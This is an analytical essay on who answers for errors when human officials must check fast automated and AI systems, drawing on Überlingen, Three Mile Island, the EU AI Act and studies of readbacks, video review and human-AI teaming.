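Each step is weaker when officials have only seconds to decide. A tennis umpire cannot override a working line-calling system, and a pilot generally may not override an order from the collision-avoidance system TCAS. An air-defence operator who sees only the machine's classification can stop a launch but has no information for judging when she should.

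Letting an output stand doesn't always mean choosing it, either. The battle manager with the clearer display needed 52 seconds for her own part of a check. If she has only ten seconds, she must approve or reject a plan she hasn't checked, and rejecting a good plan may let a missile through. Her choice is then a guess about the machine's general reliability, which her employer is better placed to judge than she is.

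The last step, that she must answer for what she chose, holds only for what she could have known and done. She should answer if she was asleep, or if she approved a weapon she knew was useless in cloud. It is harder to blame her for an error nobody could have found in ten seconds.

The organisation that sets a time limit makes a larger choice than the official who works under it. Suppose a machine issues 1,000 orders a month, of which 30 are wrong, and an official with ten seconds for each order catches one wrong order in ten. She then approves 27 wrong orders a month. Suppose also that she would catch half of the 30 if she had a full minute for each order. The time limit then accounts for 12 of the 27. She can't tell which orders those are, but an organisation that tests its officials can know roughly how many to expect. The organisation may still be right to keep the limit, because waiting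 can also do harm.

The best defence of the argument is that officials who expect blame will prepare better and complain about bad equipment, which is probably true if they are free to complain or refuse. But managers who expect blame have the same motive, and they can change the equipment.

### Whether anyone can answer for a learning machine

In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) argues that nobody can fairly be held responsible for what some machines do. He starts from the principle that responsibility requires control, which means knowing the relevant facts, being able to decide freely and having real alternatives. The manufacturer of an ordinary machine passes control to the operator by specifying in the manual what the machine will do. The operator is then responsible if it behaves as specified, and the manufacturer is responsible if it doesn't.

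A machine that keeps learning while in use breaks this arrangement, because neither the manufacturer nor the operator can any longer predict what it will do. Matthias adds that a person cannot supervise a machine that is better informed than she is or too fast for her, as is the case in much of the work in this field. He thinks society can't do without such machines, so it faces a growing number of harms for which it would be unjust to blame anyone.

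The gap does not cover most of the accidents described so far. TCAS, Patriot and line-calling systems follow fixed rules, so on his account the operator could learn from a manual where she stands. The manuals failed at this over Überlingen because they gave the Tupolev's crew contradictory instructions about TCAS. A learned system that stays fixed between updates is an intermediate case, because its behaviour doesn't drift during a shift but no manual can list its errors.

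A good reply is that people can be responsible for a risk even if they could not have predicted the particular harm. The manager in the dispatch example could not have known which caller the system would fail, but he could have found out that it did badly with the dialect. Matthias rejects statistics as an answer because errors can still happen even if we know that 97% of lifts run close to their best performance. He is right that a rate doesn't show who is to blame for one bad ruling, but he also grants that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without advertising their dangers. This leaves a real gap in blame for the single ruling, but a much smaller one for the decision to use the machine. He also points out that society already pays for some accidents that are nobody's fault, through taxes and insurance, so victims can be compensated even when nobody is to blame.

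### Blame on the nearest human

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, worries about the opposite outcome, in which people do blame somebody, but choose the wrong person. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a "moral crumple zone", the nearest human operator takes the blame for technology she had little control over, which protects the technology's reputation.

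One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The operators shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor because they thought it held too much water. The control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water in a critical tank, and a related reading misled the operators. The presidential commission described these design faults but also wrote that the equipment was good enough to have kept the accident minor "except for human failures".

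Her discussion of Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed 228 people, shows how a time limit can determine who gets the blame. Under the certification standards she describes, an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the pilot then fails, the autopilot has still met its standard, so only the pilot is left to blame. A US regulation also makes the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft, however much of the flying the software does.

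She also discusses the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 with a safety driver at the wheel. Uber's software had misclassified the pedestrian, and the car's built-in safety features were disabled while that software was driving. Within days, the local police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and did not rule out charges against the driver. Prosecutors later declined to charge Uber, and in 2023 the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation.

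The driver had also been looking at her phone, which points to the idea's main weakness, that the nearest human may have had little control and still have failed at the part she did control. Elish thinks the Air France pilots should have had enough knowledge and time to recover. She acknowledges that not every system produces a crumple zone, since the press blamed the software when the Therac-25 radiation machine overdosed patients in the 1980s. She is also writing about how the public, mainly in America, assigns blame, which may differ from what a court decides.

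### The killing and the trial after Überlingen

Vitaly Kaloyev, a Russian architect who lost his wife and two children in the Überlingen collision, held the air traffic controller, Peter Nielsen, personally responsible. On 24 February 2004, he stabbed Nielsen to death at Nielsen's home near Zurich. A Zurich court sentenced Kaloyev to eight years in prison in October 2005.

In 2007, eight employees of Skyguide, the Swiss air traffic control company, stood trial in Bülach for negligent homicide. The Irish Times' *Air traffic managers convicted over 2002 collision* reports that the managers denied guilt and blamed unprofessional conduct by the controllers. The court convicted three managers, who got 12-month suspended sentences, and fined the leader of the maintenance project 13,500 Swiss francs. It acquitted the other four. Reports differ on who all four were, but according to The Independent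 they included the controller who had gone on a break.

The court mainly faulted the staffing. Swissinfo's *Four Skyguide employees found guilty* reports that the court said two controllers on duty could have avoided the collision, and that it blamed the managers for tolerating a practice incompatible with safety rules. The managers also knew that the repairs would make the controller's work harder. The judge, quoted in DW's *Air Traffic Execs Guilty* (2007), said that leaving one controller in charge at night "goes completely against air traffic security principles".

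| | Task | Part in the collision | Outcome in court |
|---|---|---|---|
| The controller | Keeping the aircraft apart | Gave a late order without knowing what TCAS was ordering | None, as he died before the trial |
| The three managers | Running the control centre | Tolerated night shifts with one controller at work | Suspended sentences |
| The project leader | Overseeing the maintenance | Led work that cut telephone lines and disabled a warning | A fine |
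| The Tupolev's crew | Flying the aircraft | Descended against the TCAS order | None, as they died in the collision |
| The two TCAS units | Ordering matching manoeuvres | Ordered the Boeing down as the Tupolev began to descend | None, as no court can try a machine |
| Germany | Safety in its own airspace, which it had left to Skyguide | None directly | A German court found it liable to the Tupolev's airline in 2006; it appealed, and the parties settled in 2013 |

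The court punished managers for keeping single-controller nights, a practice they could have ended on any working day for years. They had much more time to act than the people involved in the last fifty seconds. Their decision left the controller with less than a minute to resolve the conflict once he saw it.

They could not escape responsibility by pointing to others who might have prevented the collision, because the judge expressly rejected that excuse. By his reasoning, several people can answer for the same ruling, whereas under the argument from the last word, only one person would.

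Nielsen was dead, so the court had no charge against him to decide, and the prosecutors had argued only that the fault was not solely his. The Irish Times therefore went too far in concluding that the verdict cleared his name. Skyguide's interim head said the tragedy came primarily from "systemic causes in the interplay between people, technology and procedures". That is a fair description of the night but a poor defence for managers, since arranging that interplay was their job.

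The case largely applies to learned systems too. A manager who allows ten seconds for a check that his own tests show takes 52 is in much the same position as one who tolerates an unstaffed post. But the Zurich court could judge the managers by established safety rules. Few rules yet cover how much time or information an official needs when working with a learned system, so a manager could more easily claim that he didn't know.

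### A conviction after the machines had worked

Another Swiss case shows that courts don't always hold people higher up the hierarchy responsible. On 12 April 2013, a Ryanair crew asked to climb without giving their call sign, and the controller cleared a different Ryanair flight instead. The crew who had asked read the clearance back with their own flight number and began to climb towards a Portuguese airliner. The controller didn't react to the readback, and 46 seconds later a conflict alarm went off on the ground. TCAS also issued both crews instructions to take evasive action, which they followed at once. The aircraft passed 0.8 nautical miles apart horizontally and 650 feet apart vertically, when the rules required at least five nautical miles or 1,000 feet.

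Nobody was hurt, but the controller received a suspended fine for negligently disrupting public transport. His defence argued that the warning systems had prevented any concrete danger. The Swiss Federal Criminal Court rejected this in *TPF 2019 8* (2019), reasoning that such systems exist to warn of danger, so their orders to take evasive action were evidence that a collision had been close. The Federal Supreme Court upheld the conviction in June 2019. According to AIN's *ATC Reps Warn of Safety Fallout from Swiss Court Ruling* (2019), it was the first legally binding conviction of a controller in Switzerland.

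In *Conviction of air traffic controller* (2019), the law firm VISCHER criticises the ruling. It argues that aviation deliberately relies on several layers of protection, and that the court treated one slip as a crime although the other layers had caught it. It also worries that the ruling could weaken "just culture", the practice of letting staff report honest mistakes without punishment unless they were grossly negligent.

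The court has the better argument about danger. If a working backup excused the error it caught, every improvement in the machine would allow the human to be more careless. VISCHER is more persuasive about the punishment. An organisation learns about its machines and staff largely from people who report near misses, and a controller who expects prosecution has reason to keep quiet. Other Swiss judges have been more lenient. Skyguide reports that Zurich's Superior Court acquitted a different controller over a near miss in 2012. According to Swissinfo, a revision of the aviation law would put just culture into statute. AeCS's *LFG Amendment Passed by a Clear Majority in the National Council* (2026) reports that the National Council, one chamber of parliament, passed the bill by 130 votes to 60 in June 2026. In August the bill was still before the other chamber.

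### Control without a hand on the button

Some philosophers want to use the machine's design to settle in advance who will answer for a failure. The usual term for this is "meaningful human control". Veluwenkamp (2022) explains in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* that the term is meant to describe the kind of control that prevents responsibility gaps.

The best-known account, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), sets two conditions for such control. The "tracking" condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it. The "tracing" condition requires that every outcome be traceable to at least one human in the chain of design and operation.

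The tracking and tracing conditions suit fast rulings better than the NATO working group's conditions, which require the person in control to have time to engage with the system. The human in the tracing condition can be an engineer or a commander who made a decision months earlier. TCAS comes close to meeting both conditions, although a pilot may not overrule it. It responds to distance, closing speed and altitude under rules chosen by engineers and regulators who understand them. The Patriot system that shot down the Tornado in 2003 arguably failed the tracking condition even though an operator could have held fire, because it applied a broad definition of an anti-radiation missile and did not respond to the most important fact, that the aircraft was friendly.

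Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition requires someone who understands, or is in a position to understand, what the system can do and that others may hold them to account. This answers the objection that a design team could satisfy the condition on paper by naming a senior person who understands little about the system. Their tracking condition is harder to defend for learned systems. A call-ranking model may seem to respond to how ill the patient is when it actually responds to how clearly the caller speaks, and a test with few dialects may not reveal the difference.

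### When oversight protects the system

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2021) argues that requiring human oversight can make matters worse, because most research shows that people cannot reliably catch an algorithm's errors and biases. Policies that rely on them to do so can create a false sense of security. The human check helps to legitimise a flawed system, so an agency may adopt one because a person will check it. When the check fails, the agency and the vendor face less pressure to answer for the result.

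In the dispatch example, somebody would probably have demanded a test if the manager had planned to let the system rank calls alone. Adding a dispatcher who had ten seconds to object made the plan look safe but did little to reduce the risk.

The strongest reply is that the evidence on human checks is more varied than Green's general conclusion suggests. In the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled, people and machines together beat either alone in tasks where people were the better judges. Green's proposal would still allow oversight that works. He wants agencies to show evidence that a form of oversight works before they adopt the algorithm, and to submit that justification to public review. If an official has only seconds to decide, the agency would need to test the check under that time limit, which would cost little compared with a failed dispatch system.

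### What the rules require

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. They must also be able to remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on the system; the article's term for this is "automation bias". For remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd, two people must generally verify a match separately before anyone acts on it.

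The Act lists systems that rank emergency calls or help dispatch ambulances as high-risk. It does not cover military systems, and civil aviation mostly comes under its own safety law.

None of these duties applies yet. The high-risk rules were due to apply in August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July postponed them, as The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed uses, including dispatch, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already regulates.

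The article partly answers Green's criticism. It places the main duty on the company that provides the system, and a separate article requires the organisation that uses it to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. But the first article sets no minimum time for a check, so a dispatcher who understands automation bias still has only ten seconds. A court could reasonably decide that oversight is not effective if nobody has time to perform it. The Act would then provide the kind of standard that the judges in Bülach already had for staffing. The power to reverse an output also fits badly with a precedence rule like the one for TCAS, although the words "appropriate and proportionate" may leave room for one.

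The US military uses a looser standard. Directive 3000.09, which the Department of Defense reissued in January 2023, requires autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't require a person to approve each shot, so the judgement can come earlier, when a commander decides where, when and against what the weapon may fire. Most new autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials, but the directive exempts some supervised systems that defend bases and vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, when operators have the least time to judge.

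The directive also requires everyone who authorises, directs or operates such a weapon to act with appropriate care and follow the law of war. On a plain reading, a commander who orders a battery to fire automatically must answer for that order, even if the operator had no time to judge the target.

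## Design practices and the evidence for each

Sport, aviation, medicine and the armed forces have tried about a dozen ways of organising work to help an official and a machine decide well together. The evidence is much stronger for some than for others. Commanders and managers need to know which ones work because they make the important choices in advance, as when a commander orders automatic fire before any target appears or a manager gives dispatchers ten seconds to object.

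The best evidence would come from a trial, in which an organisation uses a practice in randomly chosen real cases and compares them with the rest. An experiment makes the same comparison in a laboratory or simulator. Records of accidents and ordinary work are weaker evidence, because something other than the practice may explain the result, and expert opinion is weaker still. No trial seems to have shown that any practice in the table improves rulings that an official and a machine make together. The Copenhagen trial comes closest, but it tested an alert alone and found no significant benefit.

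| Practice | Failure it targets | Best evidence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precedence rule | Opposite orders | Accident record | Nobody may correct the favoured partner |
| Machine acts alone under set conditions | No time for a human check | Accident record | Nobody stops a wrong action |
| Safe default | Neither partner is sure | Expert opinion | Needless interventions |
| Visible sign that the machine is working | Silent failure | Accident record | One more thing to watch |
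| Closed-loop messages | Misheard or ambiguous rulings | Records of ordinary work | Seconds per message |
| Advice timed to suit the time budget | Copied errors, slow rulings | Experiment | Slower answers or more copying |
| Fewer alerts and options | Ignored alerts, unexamined plans | Records and experiments on radio messages | Some real problems raise no alert |
| Rehearsed takeover | Slow or clumsy takeover | Experiment, mostly with drivers | Training time |
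| Joint training | Crew members who do not speak up | Mixed studies of human teams | Training time |
| Stopping the clock | Too little time | Record of ordinary work | Delay, and evidence that can mislead |
| Feedback on outcomes | Wrong expectations of the machine | Comparison between experiments | Tracing what happened |
| Testing the pair | Rare, severe joint failures | Experiment | Money and expertise |

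### Settling the ruling in advance

A precedence rule deals with opposite orders. The evidence is an accident record, above all the collision that led to the present TCAS rule.

A rule can also favour an action instead of a partner. At a dispatch desk, a rule might let either the dispatcher or the software send an ambulance, but let only the dispatcher call it back. Suppose the dispatcher misses 20% of a certain kind of emergency and the software misses 15%. If their errors are unrelated, both miss only 3%. However, the rule also leads to more needless trips. If each wrongly sends an ambulance on 2% of other calls, together they do so on almost 4%.

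Some decisions must be carried out faster than a person can act, even when nobody disputes them, so the machine has to act alone. The ground-collision system on US fighters acts alone in this way and has reportedly saved several lives. Its designers specified in advance when it should act, using a narrow condition that it can compute from measurements. With a learned system, the organisation also has to know how often the machine is right when the condition holds, which takes many cases to measure.

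Suppose a dispatch centre will let software send ambulances on its own above a certain confidence score, if it is wrong in fewer than 1 in 1,000 of those cases. Software with an error rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 would have about a 5% chance of getting 3,000 cases in a row right (0.999^3,000 ≈ 0.05). So the centre needs about 3,000 cases without an error to rule out a worse rate with 95% confidence, and it has to start counting again when the supplier updates the model.

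A safe default covers the case in which neither partner is sure and the time budget runs out. Let *p* be the chance that the emergency is real, *M* the harm of missing it and *N* the harm of responding needlessly. The default should be to respond if *p·M* is greater than *(1 − p)·N*, which means

*p > N / (M + N)*

If missing a cardiac arrest is 28 times as bad as sending a full response needlessly, the threshold is one in 29, or about 3.4%.

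This practice suits dispatch because an ambulance can turn back, which keeps *N* small. It suits air defence badly because the safer default depends on the situation. Holding fire was safer over Iraq in 2003, when nearly every aircraft was friendly, but it could be disastrous in a heavy missile attack. Replaying the point in tennis is less neutral than it sounds, since it took away a point that Pavlyuchenkova had apparently won.

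The support for safe defaults is mostly expert opinion. *Aligning Human-Agent Teamwork Plans with Human Factors in Time-Critical Decision Making* includes prepared routines among its six guidelines for people who work with software agents under time pressure. The guidelines come from the literature and workshops with experts, so they are sensible things to try but don't show how much each would help.

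### Showing that the machine works and what it has decided

Wimbledon dealt with its silent failure by removing the switch that had caused it. A visible sign that the system is working would also cover causes nobody has thought of. This works best when the machine produces something regularly, so that people notice when it is missing. Viewers of the Qatar–Switzerland match noticed the outage in the offside system when no animation appeared, because one had accompanied every earlier offside decision that day, according to Mint.

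A status indicator should depend on the function that matters, because a green light that shows only that the power is on can be worse than no light. A dispatcher who can see the caller's words appear on her screen knows that the software is receiving the call and can see when it has misheard an address. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) describes a more demanding version of this idea, in which the machine would show people how its picture of the world is wrong even when it has not detected the error. A live transcript does this for misheard words, but not for a wrong conclusion drawn from words the software heard correctly.

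Closed-loop communication deals with misheard and ambiguous messages. *Effect of blindfolding the lead resuscitator on frequency of closed-loop communication* describes a sequence in which the sender addresses a request to a named person, the receiver reads it back, and the sender confirms it. The armed forces and aviation used the method first, and medicine later adopted it for resuscitation.

In *Closed loop communication improves task completion in pediatric trauma resuscitation* (2017), El-Shafy, Delgado and colleagues found that hospital teams treating injured children completed closed-loop orders sooner than other orders. At any given moment, an unfinished closed-loop order was 3.6 times as likely to be completed as any other unfinished order (95% confidence interval 2.5 to 5.3). The average order took 3.85 minutes.

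The figure of 3.6 probably overstates the method's effect, because the orders were not randomly assigned. A leader may be more likely to get a reply when she gives a simple order to someone who is standing ready, and that order would have been quick anyway. Some of the effect is plausibly real, because a named person who has repeated an order can hardly assume it was meant for somebody else.

People also use closed-loop communication less than they are supposed to. Only 26% of the orders that El-Shafy and colleagues recorded were closed-loop. *Completeness and Audibility of Verbal Orders for Medications and Blood Products* found closed loops in 111 of 151 orders for medication and 13 of 21 for blood. That study followed an incident in which a young woman with O-negative blood received O-positive blood after an incomplete spoken order. According to *The use of specific coordination behaviours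 to manage information processing*, trauma teams used closed loops less in real life than in simulation, and their most common confirmation was something like "yes" or "OK". A team that closes loops in a drill may therefore fail to do so in a real emergency.

Repeating an instruction back catches mistakes only if someone checks the repetition. Analyses of American air traffic recordings from the 1990s found mistakes in at most about 1% of pilots' readbacks, but controllers left some 40% of those mistakes uncorrected. Software can also repeat an instruction word for word and then produce output that doesn't depend on it. The confirmation should therefore name the ruling that now stands, which "check complete" at Tottenham didn't do. A confirmation such as "Cardiac-arrest response, 14 Mill Road" shows a dispatcher what the software has sent and where.

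This adds a few seconds to each message, but more structure does not always make a team slower. *Effects of the application of a checklist during trauma resuscitations*, a systematic review, describes work by Kelleher and colleagues in which trauma teams completed tasks an average of nine seconds faster with a checklist (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 13.8). The share of resuscitations that followed the recommended order also rose, from 26% to 59%. Perhaps the teams spent some time reading the list but saved more by not having to work out what came next.

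### When to show advice, and how much

An official who sees the machine's answer first may never form a view of her own. The Mint column recommends that referees, judges and loan officers record their judgement before they see the machine's output, and use the output only to test that judgement. The idea comes from forensic science, where "sequential unmasking" keeps examiners from seeing the expected answer until they have reached a finding. Baseball's plate umpires already make their call before they see the machine's.

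The evidence for answering before seeing an AI's advice is experimental. In timed puzzles run by Swaroop and colleagues, people who did this copied fewer of the AI's errors but took 14 seconds longer. An official with a minute to spare should usually answer first. If she has time only to form a view or read the AI's, she will probably do better seeing the advice at the start, because a guess gives her little to test it against.

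Software can combine the two by holding back its advice for a few seconds and then showing it whether or not the official has answered. It can also interrupt her only when its answer differs from hers. If their answers match on 95 calls in 100, she gets five interruptions instead of 100. She gets no warning when both make the same error, but seeing the matching advice would not have warned her either.

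Reducing the number of alerts saves time in the same way and may also make people take the remaining ones more seriously. Suppose 100 patients have a condition. A sensitive system flags 85 of them along with several hundred healthy people. Because so many alerts are false, staff act on only 60% of them and reach 51 patients. A stricter system flags only 75 patients and far fewer healthy people. If staff now act on 90% of alerts, they reach about 67 patients, even though the system flags fewer of them.

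Those percentages are invented, and the result depends on whether staff do respond more often. The stricter system is better only if they act on more than 68% of its alerts. An organisation can measure how often staff respond in its own control room before changing the threshold. It should also find out which ten patients the stricter system no longer flags, because if they all speak the same dialect, the change has moved the risk onto one group.

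There is better evidence that each message should contain few items. According to a study for the FAA by Prinzo, Hendrix and Hendrix (2009), field data and laboratory studies from the 1990s linked more complex controller messages to more readback errors by pilots. Unlike a radio message, an alert on a screen can be read twice. But a dispatcher reads it while listening to a caller, and one proposed ruling with one reason is about as much as she can be expected to take in.

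### Practising together

Experiments with automated cars found that drivers resumed control faster after some practice, which supports rehearsing takeovers. But the usual experiment is easier than real life because the car signals the driver to take over. Officials also need to practise for cases where the machine stops without warning or keeps giving plausible wrong answers, because rehearsals that always begin with an alarm train them to wait for one.

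Rehearsal in a simulator takes staff time. Practising on real cases without the machine also reduces accuracy if the official does worse alone. Suppose she is right 80% of the time alone and 90% with the machine. Working one shift in 20 without it then lowers her average by half a percentage point. That loss may be acceptable if it keeps up her skills, but it falls entirely on the people whose cases she decides during that shift.

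Joint training covers more than practising a takeover. The airlines' version, crew resource management, grew out of a 1979 NASA workshop on accidents in which crews had the information they needed but did not use it properly. Crews learn to divide the workload, state what they think is happening, and question a senior colleague. The training is meant to get someone like the Tupolev's copilot to repeat his objection, and someone like the instructor to take it seriously.

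Its measured effects are mixed. A 2006 review of evaluations by Eduardo Salas and colleagues found that trainees generally liked the training, but results for learning and behaviour varied. The reviewers could not establish whether it had made flying safer. Accidents are so rare that an airline could benefit for years without any visible change in its safety record. Deaths are more common in surgery, and a 2010 study by Julia Neily and colleagues found that mortality fell further in US veterans' hospitals that had introduced similar training than in those that had not yet. The hospitals were not randomly assigned, so other differences between them may explain part of the gap.

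*Team leader communication in ad hoc teams*, a systematic review, includes a simulation study in which leaders who communicated well tended to have teams that worked well together (correlation about 0.60). Some of that correlation arises because the leader is part of the team the observers rated. The correlation also doesn't show that training a poor leader would improve the team.

Adapting the method to an AI official would mean adding the machine to the exercises. A crew could practise saying which mode the machine is in, challenging its output and agreeing on who checks what. Skitka and Mosier's crews showed that having another person present is not enough. Rank can also affect whose warnings people heed. *Psychology at the screen* (Walker, Staniforth and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of Dutch football in which referees were more likely to dismiss the recommendations of younger, less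 experienced and lower-ranked video assistants. People may also treat a machine as if it had a rank, and joint training is a chance to discuss whether it deserves that rank.

### Stopping the clock

A sport can give its officials more time to decide by stopping play. *Video assistant referees (VAR)* (2021) measured the effect of doing so in 2,195 football matches in 13 countries. Video assistants checked 9,732 possible match-changing incidents, four to five a match, and the median check lasted 22 seconds. The checks led to 795 reviews. The referee went to the monitor in 534 of these, with a median length of 62 seconds, and relied on the video assistant alone in the other 261, with a median length of 15 seconds. The share of correct decisions rose from 92.1% to 98.3%.

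The short pause for review cut errors by nearly four-fifths, from 7.9% to 1.7%. The study compares decisions on the same incidents before and after review, so it matters little that matches weren't assigned at random. Its standard of correctness is more doubtful. Walker and colleagues point out that panels of five to ten referees determined the correct decisions, and that the study left out "grey zone" incidents on which the panel disagreed. The 98.3% accuracy after review therefore describes the clearer cases, in matches played between 2016 and 2018.

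A pause also gives the second official a chance to think again, but referees seldom disagree with the video assistant after a review. Walker and colleagues examined 1,520 Premier League matches from 2021 to 2025 and found 245 occasions on which a referee reviewed his own decision at the monitor. He changed it on 233 of them, or 95%. We would expect a high rate if video assistants intervene only over clear errors, but also if referees defer to whoever sends them to the monitor. Sending referees to review some decisions that the video assistant considers correct would help distinguish these explanations, though no league is likely to try it in real matches.

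The evidence officials examine during the pause can itself change the ruling. In *The impact of video speed on the decision-making process of sports officials*, Spitz, Moors and colleagues (2018) showed 88 elite referees 60 tackles from international matches. Each referee saw half of the tackles at normal speed and half at quarter speed. After each one, the referee had ten seconds to choose between no card, a yellow card and a red card, which sends the player off.

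When referees watched fouls in slow motion, their odds of making a more severe decision were about two and a half times as high, which would raise a 20% chance of a red card to about 38%. They were not significantly more accurate, agreeing with an expert panel on 63% of the slow-motion clips and 61% of the others. Spitz and colleagues suggest that players seem to have more time to think in slow motion, so their fouls look more deliberate.

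Mather and Breivik (2020), in *Is the perception of intent by association football officials influenced by video playback speed?*, tested 80 elite English officials and got a different result. Slow motion made them judge yellow-card fouls more mildly and red-card fouls more severely. They called 53.8% of incidents deliberate in slow motion and 56.3% at normal speed. Spitz's explanation predicts the opposite, but the difference was not significant. When officials saw both speeds, the order made little difference.

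Differences in method may explain some of this. Spitz and colleagues showed each clip once, and the slow version contained the same action as the fast one. Mather and Breivik showed every incident twice and kept all clips to six seconds, so the slow versions left out more of the build-up. Breivik worked for the organisation that runs refereeing in English professional football, which had an interest in the answer, though the method does not appear biased towards it. Both experiments found that replay speed affects how serious a foul looks, but it is unsettled whether slow motion makes referees harsher overall.

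Football's rule that officials should generally judge the force of a foul at normal speed has almost no downside and makes sense under either result. The same problem occurs in other fields when people isolate a moment to inspect it. For example, a dispatcher who replays four seconds of a call may hear a gasp clearly but lose track of how the caller has been describing the patient.

Stopping the clock gives a reviewer time to look back, but the reviewer must then decide how far. At the 2026 World Cup, officials cancelled an Egyptian goal against Argentina for a foul more than 80 metres from where the ball went in. Western News reports that two former referees disagreed about whether the foul was part of the same attack, and that FIFA sets no limit of time or distance. Two researchers at Western University in Canada, who wrote the article, propose that the referee's original call should define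 what the video assistant checks. Their proposal is expert opinion, but it would prevent a reviewer from searching backwards until he finds something.

Few officials outside sport can pause events while they decide. A dispatcher can't pause a cardiac arrest, but she can often gain time by taking a first step that is easy to reverse, such as sending the nearest ambulance before she knows exactly what is wrong.

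### Telling people how their cases turned out

Few experiments have told participants whether their answers were right, and Berger and colleagues argue that this has led researchers to underrate human-machine pairs. In the 74 studies they reexamined, the typical participant also did only one session of 30 trials, with no practice.

They compared how far the pair outperformed the better partner in experiments with and without feedback. A negative *g* means the better partner would have done better alone.

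| Experiments | Effect sizes | Pair against the better partner (*g*) | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| With feedback | 98 | 0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
| Without feedback | 272 | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| With feedback and explanations | 24 | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |
| With explanations only | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |

The finding in the last row has the strongest support. When the AI gave reasons and people never learned whether it had been right, human-AI pairs did clearly worse than the better partner alone. Reasons make an answer more convincing whether or not it is correct, and without feedback people can't learn which reasons to distrust. With feedback, explanations seem to become useful, though that estimate rests on 24 effect sizes and its interval includes zero.

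This is weaker evidence than the experiments it draws on. None of the 74 studies randomly assigned participants to receive feedback or not, so the studies with feedback may have differed in other ways. Berger and colleagues found an association in the same direction when they controlled for each of the other features in the original meta-analysis, and they call for experiments that would test the cause directly. In trial-by-trial data from three studies, they also found that people came to follow a better AI over time only if the task gave them useful information.

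Feedback for most officials takes a lot of work because somebody has to trace the outcome. A dispatch centre needs hospital records, and a battle manager may never learn what an aircraft was. Officials can also learn the wrong lesson from late or selective feedback. Dispatchers who hear only about the cardiac arrests they missed will learn to send a full response to everyone, so they also need to hear about a fair sample of needless responses.

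### Testing the pair

A supplier usually reports how often its AI system is right, and the organisation already knows something about how well its staff perform, but neither predicts how well the two will perform together. Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods at Ohio State University have developed a method for testing this joint performance, called Joint Activity Testing, which they describe in *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025).

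The testers choose difficult cases, including some where the machine does well, some where it is mediocre and some where it is badly wrong. People from the relevant profession work through them with and without the machine. The testers measure these people's judgements and plot them against the quality of the machine's output. This produces a curve instead of a single score. The important part is the lower end, where the machine's output is misleading and the person has to notice.

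Their largest test used an AI early-warning tool for hospital patients. In it, 450 nursing students, most of them undergraduates, and 12 licensed nurses each rated how concerned they were about the patients in ten historical intensive-care cases. They worked with no AI, with a predicted percentage chance of an emergency, with notes marking the relevant data, or with both the prediction and the notes. Good performance meant more concern for patients who were heading for an emergency and less for those who were not.

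Participants did 53% to 67% better than they did without AI when its predictions were most accurate, and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading. AI Frontiers expresses these changes relative to how well people distinguished emergencies from other patients on their own. If people without AI rated their concern at 7 for emergencies and 3 for other patients, a 100% fall would close that four-point gap, and a 120% fall would leave them slightly more concerned about the patients who were not emergencies.

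People and the algorithm looked complementary when tested separately, because the algorithm struggled with some cases that participants found easy. But participants got those easy cases wrong when they saw a misleading prediction. Notes pointing to the contrary evidence hardly helped when the prediction was also on the screen. Rayo told Ohio State University that the prediction, a solid red bar, "swept everything else away". Notes shown without a prediction also helped when the algorithm was right and hurt when it was wrong, but the effects were smaller. A designer who expects bad errors might therefore show the evidence without the prediction and accept a smaller gain when the algorithm is right.

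An average can hide the cases in which a machine makes people's judgement worse. Suppose the machine is very accurate for 95 patients in 100, where it improves people's judgement by 60%, and very misleading for the other five, where it worsens it by 110%. The average improvement is still about 51%. If the machine becomes accurate for 99 patients in 100, the average rises to about 58%, but it still worsens judgement by 110% for the remaining patient. A buyer who sees only the average can't tell whether five patients in 100 will get worse care than they would without the machine.

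The study has limits as a guide to officials. Historical cases have no deadline, and students may be easier to mislead than nurses with years on a ward, although according to AI Frontiers, experience does not reliably predict who recovers from a machine's mistakes. The testers also chose how often the machine would be wrong, so the results show how people respond to errors of different sizes but not how common those errors are, which the organisation has to work out itself. Morey, Rayo and Woods are promoting their own method, but they admit it is slow and expensive and needs specialists. Most of their earlier tests had only 20 to 30 participants, which is probably what a control room could manage.

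### Where the practices conflict

A readback adds time to every case but prevents a delay in only a few, so it saves time overall only if the chance of an error, multiplied by the delay the error would cause, is greater than the time the readback takes. Suppose one address in 100 is wrong and a wrong address delays the ambulance by ten minutes. The expected loss is six seconds a call, so a four-second readback saves time. If the error would delay the ambulance by only two minutes, the expected loss is 1.2 seconds, and the same readback takes more time than it saves. A dispatcher should therefore repeat only the address and the ruling.

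Requiring an independent first answer has a similar problem, because it delays the urgent cases as well as the others. Fourteen extra seconds hardly matter to a patient with a broken wrist, but a patient in cardiac arrest needs the software's advice to reach the dispatcher immediately, and the dispatcher is still trying to find out which kind of patient this is. The software can use its own estimate of urgency to decide how long to hold back its advice. That gives it some influence over an answer that was supposed to be independent, and dispatchers will learn that an early alert means the software suspects an urgent case.

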